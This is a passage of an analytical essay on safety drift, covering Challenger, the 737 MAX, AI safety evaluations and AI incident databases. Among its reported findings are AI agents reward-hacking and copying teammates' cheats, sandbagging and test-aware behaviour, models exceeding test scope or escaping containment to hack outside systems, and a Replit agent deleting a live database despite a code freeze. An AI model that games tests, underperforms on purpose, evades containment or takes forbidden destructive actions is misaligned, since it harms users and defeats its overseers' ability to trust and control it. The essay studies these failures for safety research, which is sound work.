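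Her account fits the last months before the accident less well. By then some engineers had evidently stopped regarding the damage as normal, but the decision makers had not. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of a "catastrophe". Vaughan treats the word as a routine category that NASA applied to more than 700 parts, but Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report on the repair effort with "HELP!". Ebeling later testified that he had wanted Thiokol to stop shipping motors but had not told the right people. The *Challenger* Commission found that senior NASA managers apparently did not know about the launch constraint, although the agency's rules required Marshall to tell them.

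On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people in three places held a teleconference about the cold forecast for the next morning. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature on flight 15. Thiokol had never made such a recommendation, and some of its hurried charts contradicted the limit. Marshall's managers challenged the analysis. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. When Marshall asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. Vaughan reports that people at the other sites had been preparing to cancel and did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. *Challenger* launched with its joints at about 31°F and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard.

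Better evidence on temperature was available. In early 1985 tests, a compressed O-ring at 100°F kept contact as the surfaces moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. But on the night before launch, managers compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. Across all flights, the field joints had heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, although the Commission chose its dividing line after the accident.

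The run of safe flights was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because 24 successes in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per launch.

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. Insulating foam had broken off during launches for years, and managers had treated the damage as a maintenance matter. Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that budget cuts and schedule pressure had undone many of the reforms that followed *Challenger*. The official investigation also found that NASA had not fixed the causes of the *Challenger* accident. Vaughan worked on the investigation board's staff, so its finding is not an independent test of her theory, but the case does suggest that an organisation can return to unsafe practices even when it knows its own history.

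### Drift and weakened oversight

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker extended these ideas in *Drift into Failure* (2011), which treats drift mainly as a change in what people compare their decisions with. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that organisations under competitive pressure move towards the limit of safe operation by small adaptations, each of which makes the next easier to justify. A manager who cuts a safety reserve by 5% has barely changed last year's practice, but twenty such cuts, each taking 5% of what remains, leave only 36% of the original reserve.

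NASA's engineers could see the damage to the O-rings and debate it. An organisation can also lose safety margin without any visible damage, through work that everyone involved regards as normal, so staff have little reason to file an incident report.

A regulator could notice such changes by holding a company to an older or stricter standard. That check weakened in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing chose to modify its existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines costly simulator training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing first intended MCAS for rare, steep climbs, but later gave it more control over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, assessing each change as acceptable. In October 2018 and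 March 2019, MCAS reacted to faulty sensor data and forced two aircraft down, killing all 346 people aboard.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. The arrangement looked sensible because these employees knew the aircraft well and decades of cooperation had been mostly successful. A congressional investigation, which Barkett and colleagues cite, found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers when those engineers raised concerns. But delegation alone cannot explain the crashes, because it had mostly worked for decades. A stronger explanation would show how the FAA's checks on delegated work had changed over time.

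### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett and colleagues map four mechanisms from these cases onto the companies that build the most advanced AI models:

- **Production pressure.** Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like friction. People who urge caution then have to prove that a release is dangerous.
- **False assurance from past success.** Companies treat good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and each release becomes the baseline for the next.
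- **Structural secrecy.** Safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, so a warning may not reach the people who decide on a release.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Companies write, apply and enforce the policies that are supposed to constrain them, and most of the expertise needed to check their work is in-house.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Several safety researchers have left AI companies and publicly accused them of putting products ahead of safety, which supports the claim about structural secrecy. But for the claim that the burden of proof has shifted, the paper relies mainly on theoretical and strategic writing about AI races rather than records of release decisions. It also mentions the July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation, though one failure cannot establish a trend. "Erosion"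 may also be the wrong word for the weak oversight, since AI companies have never had a strong regulator.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence of normalization of deviance at AI developers. Researchers' departures, revised safety policies and gaps between test results and real-world safety are consistent with it, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. A company that relaxes a rule may have forgotten why it mattered, or it may have found that the rule did not work. Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI developers are more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was at a similar stage, but doubt that awareness is enough.

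Barkett and colleagues propose a test that could show whether companies are learning or normalizing deviance when they revise their safety policies. Researchers would collect successive versions of the policies, record whether each revision made them stricter or looser, and compare the dates with outside events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and should refine or strengthen the thresholds at which a model's capabilities require more protection. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become entrenched. Barkett and colleagues leave this test for future work.

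The timing of a policy revision alone would be a poor guide to whether competitive pressure caused it. If competitive events, such as rivals' releases, arrive at random and on average once every two weeks, about 88% of all revisions will follow one within 30 days by chance. Researchers would need to compare the real dates with that baseline. They would also need a rule for mixed events, because a rival's powerful new model both puts pressure on a company and gives it new information about what such models can do. The content of a revision may therefore reveal more than its date. A company that has learned something should be able to name the finding that led to the revision, and the revision should address that finding.

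### Is drift only visible in hindsight?

The hindsight problem with latent conditions also applies to drift, since almost any earlier compromise can look like a step towards the accident. Rasmussen bases his claim of systematic migration on Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and other disasters. Barkett and colleagues say that they chose their three cases for the quality of the records, and that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure.

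Suppose that ten of 100 similar organisations have a serious accident, and that investigators find drift in nine of the ten. If 81 of the other 90 had also drifted, one in ten organisations had an accident whether or not it had drifted, so drift added no risk. If only 18 of the 90 had drifted, the risk was 33% for an organisation that had drifted and about 1% for one that had not. Accident reports would look the same in both cases, since they cover only the ten organisations that had accidents.

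Vaughan's method deals with only part of this problem. She worked largely from documents written before the accident, so she could follow what people believed at the time. But she also found that "acceptable risk" appeared across the shuttle programme. NASA accepted known flaws in many components that never destroyed a shuttle, and it halted flights to repair others, including a cracked fuel duct. Comparing all these flaws could show whether the O-ring decisions differed from the harmless ones in some way that people could have recognised in 1985.

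In her later work, Vaughan compares NASA with US air traffic control, which was also chronically underfunded but avoided comparable disasters. In 2004, the FAA began merging the Boston area's radar control rooms during a staff shortage and a change of equipment. The new room was so large that controllers could not hear one another, and the first two trainees from a smaller site failed to qualify on Boston's airspace. Controllers already had a legal right to help design such changes. A group of managers, union representatives and controllers argued over the problems, rearranged the room and divided the airspace differently. Vaughan thinks a similarly open argument might have changed the outcome of the *Challenger* teleconference.

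Her comparison is valuable because, as she notes, few studies pair a failed organisation with a similar one that stayed safe. However, the two also differed in other ways: aircraft are standardised while the shuttle was experimental, and controllers have a union and learn of most mistakes within minutes. With only two organisations, and both outcomes known in advance, nobody can tell which difference mattered.

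A convincing study would begin before the outcomes were known. Researchers would fix their definition of drift, choose a group of organisations that do similar work, and regularly record the same things in each, such as relaxed limits, repeated waivers and overruled objections. They would follow every organisation, including those where nothing went wrong. Because serious accidents are rare, they would probably also have to count near misses and smaller incidents. A study of AI companies could begin with their published safety policies, but it would also need internal records of exemptions, because staff can make more and more exceptions to a policy without changing its text.

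## What do AI safety evaluations test, and what do they miss?

AI companies' safety policies depend heavily on evaluations. If testers find that a model has a dangerous ability, its developer is supposed to add safeguards before releasing it. Evaluators mostly use capability tests, red-teaming and searches for hidden triggers, and passing means something different for each.

Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a challenge in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. If a model can't retrieve the data, testers have found no dangerous ability, but that result holds only for the tools, instructions and time they provided. Someone with better tools might get further, and a model might underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.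 The score also covers only the ability under test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of AISI's 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. A count of successful retrievals would leave this out.

In red-teaming, people or other AI models search for inputs that make a model behave badly. Red-teamers try the inputs they think are most likely to cause failures, so a test that finds none doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. It shows only that one team found no failures with its methods and budget. A company can widen the search by paying the public to take part. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail.

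A model with a hidden trigger behaves well until it encounters a particular phrase, date or setting. Someone may have trained the trigger in deliberately, or it may have arisen by accident. Testers can't try every phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^25 sequences of five, and testing a million per second would take about 300 billion years. Testers therefore need shortcuts, such as inspecting the model's internal activity or using a program that adjusts an input step by step towards bad behaviour. A search that finds nothing rules out only the triggers that these methods could have found.

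Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) reflects this limit. Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment (aims or behaviour their developers did not intend) that is both pervasive and undetected. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it concedes that some forms may be harder to find than it expects.

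A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested. If the models were reacting to the test, their better behaviour might not carry over to ordinary use.

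### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose testers run n independent trials, chosen at random from the ways people will use a system, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
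|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even 3,000 trials without a failure can't rule out a rate of 1,000 failures per million uses, though the true rate may be far below that bound.

The calculation also assumes the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose testers wrote 30 versions of each of 100 scenarios. If all versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect run only 100 trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%. Using a second model as a check may also help less than it seems to, because different models often fail for the same reason. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual reasoning tasks. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause.

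The bound holds only while the system and its use stay as tested. If one request in 10,000 contains a condition under which the model always fails, a random test of 3,000 requests will miss that condition 74% of the time. If customers' habits then change so that one request in 100 contains it, the failure rate rises to 1%, ten times the bound, even though the model hasn't changed. Railway described a similar change in use, in which agents began using an API that its customers' scripts had relied on.

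A system can lose much of its safety margin before it fails, so a series of tests without failures does not show that the margin has held steady. Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers produce new safety evidence for each generation of models instead of relying on earlier uneventful releases.

### Agents that copy each other

Testers usually examine one agent at a time, while companies increasingly have agents work in teams. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested what difference this makes in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design, sample size and main analysis of each one before running it. The total counts each working session of a model as one agent, or as one agent per round if the session lasted several rounds. About 16,000 of the agents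 ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in grading to earn a passing score. Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or report the fault. Writing code that returned the expected wrong answer was cheating.

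Agents in teams could also open a shared record of code their teammates had submitted. In most conditions, an automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
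| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and a third of the agents who saw it cheated anyway. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited the label in their written reasoning. The record also shows agents a working way to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

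An evaluator who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have accurately recorded a cheating rate of 7% but would have had no sign of the 94% rate, because the agents had the same model and the same rule against cheating in both cases. The difference was a file that a test of a lone agent normally leaves out.

An evaluator wouldn't need a large team of agents to find this cheating. In many of the experiments, Vaid planted a prepared record and observed how a single agent responded. Even one sentence could be enough to prompt cheating. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. The planted work probably has to be realistic, since agents copied cheats written by other agents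 in 48 of 84 cases but copied those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

The automatic check that accepted bad code was a latent condition, and the first instance of cheating was a trigger. Vaid also ran 12 networks of 256 agents to see whether cheating would build up. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

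This is closer to accumulated fragility than anything a test of one agent can show, because each round of cheating exposed more agents to a cheat. The model never changed, so the weakness seems to have been in the shared record and the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Operators might therefore restore some safety margin by starting new conversations. Vaid has not tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

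Warnings helped mainly when they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already accepted in the record.

The results do not apply to every model or every kind of work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found a different pattern in another setting, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. It is unclear how often a first cheat appears in the teams companies run.

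### Is an inconsistent model a fragile one?

Testers can also miss failures by giving a model each question only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answered questions most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

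The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required success across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, the average fell to 86%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. All five could solve something in every family at least once, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the exam, and giving models more time to reason reduced these errors much less than it reduced errors on text.

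A fall this large can happen without the model getting worse. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row right 61% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models had already failed.

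More importantly, the exam tests each model at only one point in time, so it can't show whether a safety margin has shrunk. A model's inconsistency may have been there since training ended. Comparisons between generations don't point to a decline either. In tests of agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that reliability had improved, though much more slowly than accuracy.

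Inconsistency might still be a useful indicator of fragility. If a model answers a question correctly three times out of four, a small change in wording could probably make it fail. An operator could put the same families of questions to a deployed system every month. If the single-try score stayed level while consistency fell, the system would be growing more fragile, and an ordinary accuracy test would miss it. To validate the indicator, researchers would have to show that consistency falls before real failures occur.

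### Safe because it isn't capable enough

A model may do no catastrophic harm because it does not try to, because people would stop it, or because it lacks the ability. These reasons give very different grounds for expecting the next model to be safe.

In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low for the models it had in mid-July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.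 Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers' assessment was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were checking the company's argument and had little chance to look for evidence it had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

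A safety margin that depends on a model's limited ability shrinks as models improve. Suppose a model tries to cause a disaster, which requires completing ten steps in a row. If it succeeds at each step half the time, the whole plan works about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step, the plan works 11% of the time, and at 90%, 35% of the time. In practice, a model might retry a failed step, or its failure might alert someone. But the example shows how steady progress on single steps can turn a negligible chance of success into a substantial one.

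NASA's managers had to accept damage to the O-rings repeatedly, but a safety margin based on models' limited ability can disappear while everyone follows every rule, because developers are trying to make models better at long tasks, as customers want. Alignment training and monitoring would then have to improve fast enough to keep the overall risk from rising, and METR had less confidence in these protections.

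Anthropic's risk ratings have risen, as this argument predicts. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from models deployed in summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company's rating for misalignment had risen to "low". Two verbal ratings can't show how much the safety margin shrank, and part of the change may come from a different method or a more cautious author.

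The tests that could measure this margin are also becoming less informative. A commentary on the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning models score so highly that the tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

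The researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for testing whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to set a confident upper limit on this risk even a few months ahead. She adds that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's training has taught its models to game the alignment tests.

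Evaluators could at least look beyond a single model that is about to be released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally over one month. If METR repeated the assessment with the same questions, it could see how capabilities and safeguards had changed within each company.

### The case for hunting triggers

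Evaluators have good reason to keep searching for triggers because attackers can exploit even very rare ones. Suppose one input in ten million makes a model ignore its safety rules. A random test of 3,000 inputs has a 0.03% chance of including it, and most customers will never enter it. But an attacker who finds that input can use it every time and publish it for others. The failure rate in ordinary use gives almost no indication of this danger, so evaluators have to search for the worst input deliberately.

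Developers can also act on what such a search finds. They can rerun the harmful input, change the model or its filters, check that the failure is gone, and add the input to the tests for every later release. METR's doubt about Anthropic's monitoring may concern a more serious problem, but engineers have no comparable input to rerun. A company could respond by hiring more reviewers or writing a new policy, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether either had helped.

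Findings about whole systems can be more specific. Vaid, for example, identified the automatic acceptance of bad code as a condition and recommended labeling work "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests. Engineers could make that change and repeat the experiment. Evaluators who report a systemic weakness can make their finding much more useful by describing a test that the system fails now and would pass after a repair.

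If a harmful input works because of a deeper weakness, a filter that blocks it may leave thousands of similar inputs that still work. Reason saw the same drawback in swatting mosquitoes one at a time. Developers can check for this problem by testing variations of the input, much as Kelly and colleagues did with their families of questions. They also need to keep some variations out of training, because otherwise the model may learn to pass the test while still having the weakness.

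Red-teamers could learn more by recording how much work each failure took to find. If a team needs 40 hours to break one release and four hours to break the next, the safety margin has probably shrunk, even though a list of successful attacks would show one failure for each release. The comparison works only if the team repeats the same methods, because better attack tools could make an unchanged model look weaker.

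## What do AI incident records capture?

Outsiders learn about the failures of deployed AI systems mainly from public collections of incidents. A failure is recorded only if somebody notices it and tells a journalist, a court or a database editor. These accounts usually start with the trigger, and few of the people who give them know what condition the system was in a month earlier.

### Three public collections

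The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit group, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the database's definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) counts 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. By September 2026, the newest entries on the database's home page were incident 1697 and report 7977, though gaps in the numbering could make the true totals lower. One entry added that month concerned a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife, although the local news story about him dated from October 2022.

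The OECD's monitor uses software to group news articles into events and generate a summary, a severity and a type of harm for each. It covers both incidents and hazards, and the label can depend on a journalist's angle. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) describes agents that broke into other companies' systems, but the monitor labelled the event a hazard because the article centred on "potential dangers" and the need for regulation.

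The AI Incident Tracker, run by researchers at MIT, adds labels to the AI Incident Database's entries and collects none of its own, so it misses any event that the database misses. A language model assigns each incident a cause (a person or an AI, acting intentionally or not, before or after deployment), a severity and one of 24 types of risk. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reports that the tracker covered 1,366 incidents in March 2026.

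### Where would a latent condition go?

The core fields of the AI Incident Database are a title, a description, a date, the system, its alleged deployer and the people harmed. None of these fields records how long a weakness had been present. An editor could mention that in the description, but nobody could then count it across incidents.

One of the database's optional classification schemes comes closer. In 2022 Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor proposed a taxonomy of goals, methods and failures. An editor records what the system was for, which technology it used and which technical fault probably caused the failure, marks each label "known" or "potential", and attaches the supporting text. The list of faults includes concept drift, a form of accumulated fragility in which the patterns a model has learned stop matching the world. But Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors fill in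 the optional fields inconsistently and that most reports have only the core fields.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built a collection specifically to record how agents fail. They searched 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates and had a second person check all 487 records. Their employer sells security products for agents, so they have an interest in how the failures look, but they are open about what the collection is missing.

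| Field | What it could reveal | How often it is filled |
|---|---|---|
| Core fields, AI Incident Database | What happened, when and to whom | Nearly always |
| Optional taxonomies, AI Incident Database | Technical cause, type of harm | Missing from most reports |
| Outcome of safety controls, Agent Incident Registry | Whether a defence held, failed or was absent | 97 of 487 records |
| Agent's access to tools, Agent Incident Registry | Excessive permissions | 0 of 487 records |
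| Authority and reversibility, Agent Incident Registry | Tight coupling | Too rarely to analyse |

The fields most often left blank are those that would have recorded PocketOS's overly powerful token and the lack of an undo. Better forms alone would not help, because the public sources that Kumar and colleagues used seldom contain this information.

### From a record to a cause

Engineers have used fault trees to analyse accidents since the 1960s. The analyst starts from the loss and works backwards, joining causes with AND where all were necessary and with OR where any one would have been enough. For PocketOS, the top of the tree might be a mistaken delete command AND a token that permitted it AND no way to undo it.

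Suppose an agent sends a mistaken delete command once in 1,000 tasks, one access token in ten permits deletion, and one deletion in ten is irreversible. If these are independent, the company permanently loses data once in 100,000 tasks. If every token permits deletion and no deletion is reversible, it loses data once in 1,000 tasks, a hundredfold increase in risk with no change in the agent's behavior. A fault tree therefore treats latent conditions as causes on the same level as the trigger. However, it needs figures that incident records don't contain, and it covers only the combinations its author thought of.

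Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and list the evidence an investigator needs to test each one. For system factors, investigators need design documents and logs of changes to the model and the software around it. For contextual factors, they need the user's prompts and the permissions and state of each tool. The best evidence for cognitive errors is the agent's written reasoning, though this does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

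The change logs matter most for accumulated fragility because they have dates. Companies may not keep activity logs long enough to show it. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its rules. If a safety margin had shrunk over a year, an investigator with a month of logs would see only the end of the decline.

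### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a customer's live database. The customer had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues class the agent as semi-autonomous because it was working on a task the user had given it but issued several consequential commands without approval for each one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later said the company had begun automatically separating its development and live databases.

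The table applies Ezell and colleagues' framework to the case.

| Type of cause | What the public record supports | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The agent could run destructive commands without approval for each one | The system prompt, the surrounding software and any recent changes to either |
| Contextual factors | A freeze was in force, and the agent could reach live data | The exact permissions, how long the agent had held them and what else was in its working context |
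| Cognitive errors | The agent acted against its instructions | Whether it overlooked the freeze, misunderstood it or decided to override it |

Each possible cognitive error suggests a different fix. Repeating an instruction before every command might help an agent that had overlooked it, but would do little for one that had read the instruction and overridden it. Replit could separate the databases without knowing which error had occurred, because that would help in every case.

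We can't tell from the record whether fragility had accumulated. Agents on Replit may always have been able to reach live data, in which case the weakness was there from the start. Or customers may have gradually come to trust the agent with more important work, as Railway said had happened with its API. To decide between these explanations, we would need dated records of permissions and use from many customers, including those who lost nothing.

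### Why a rising count is hard to read

The number of recorded AI incidents is the product of how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harm is recorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that analysts must separate these three factors before drawing any conclusion about risk.

Suppose people use a chatbot 100 million times in a year, one in every million uses causes harm, and a tenth of the harmful events reach a database. The database gains ten entries. The next year, people use the chatbot 400 million times, the rate of harm per use halves, and journalists report more of the cases, so a fifth reach the database. The database gains 40 entries that year, even though each use is half as likely to cause harm.

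Mengesha and colleagues tried the separation on conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database they found two matching incidents for 2024, with an estimated two cases of harm, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. The 2025 estimate draws on individual cases, safety tests and reports about whole groups of users, including one based on a statement by OpenAI. The six individual cases account for very little of even the lowest estimate, so the increase depends heavily on when organisations published broad estimates.

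Exposure is often just as hard to measure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* measures exposure to self-driving cars by miles driven in California, which is reasonable, but for deepfakes it has to use the software's popularity on a code-sharing site. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no answer when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

News coverage also skews the records. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects incidents from posts on X, so it favours dramatic behaviour that technically skilled users are free to share. Incident records are worst at capturing slow harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that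 growing dependency or subtle persuasion rarely produces an event that anyone could report.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much their results depend on who publishes. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm, and most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers. Removing the ten largest sources raised the share involving harm to 40%. Actual harm occurred in 54% of records about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about simple assistants, but most records about assistants came from researchers reporting flaws before anyone was hurt.

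Even a perfectly measured rate of harm per use would reveal a shrinking safety margin only late. Incident records are better evidence of which kinds of failure occur. Kumar and colleagues found 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. They also examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker.

### Near misses, in aviation and in AI

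Reports of near misses would give earlier warning, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI. The AI Incident Database accepts them, but journalists have little reason to report a deletion that somebody reversed in time.

In American aviation, pilots and controllers can confidentially report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A pilot can therefore describe a misleading chart or a confusing procedure before it contributes to a crash.

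Aviation's reports still don't measure fragility directly. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that the reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen or to establish a stable trend. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research on US airlines in which past accidents helped predict later voluntary reports, so a surge in reports may follow an accident instead of warning of one. Pilots in Greece told other researchers that they held back reports for fear of blame. The main benefit of the American system, regardless of how many reports it receives, is that someone describes a latent condition while there is still time to fix it.

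AI developers probably have much of the equivalent material. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told *TIME* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Some of this material would be easy to collect. Railway now lets customers reverse an API deletion within 48 hours, so it could record each reversal of an agent's command as a near miss and divide the total by the number of deletions. Automated monitoring would miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

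### Ten incidents against eight criteria

A record helps prevent harm only if somebody acts on it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response. Its eight criteria cover whether AI was a cause, whether the incident is in scope, whether it requires immediate escalation, whether it belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether cross-border damage is irreversible, and whether it was a serious near miss. They applied the criteria to ten incidents, then varied the details to see when the result changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two to a lesser alert, and three to no response.

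The procedure worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. It also flagged one latent condition before serious harm occurred. The near-miss criterion produced an alert after researchers found an exposed database containing about 1.5 million access tokens at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents.

Harm spread across many events was much harder to detect. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. OpenAI separately estimated that about 500,000 people a week who used ChatGPT showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Neither case met the threshold for severe harm when images or conversations were assessed one at a time. Gomez and colleagues could escalate them only by grouping related events and judging their combined harm.

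Their account of that step is not entirely consistent. They report that the grouped cases passed the severity test, which requires level 4 out of 5, but also that neither case reached level 4 in any category on the quantified scale. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the procedure had no way to add up those scores. The two escalations therefore seem to rest partly on the assessors' judgement, and another team might not have made them.

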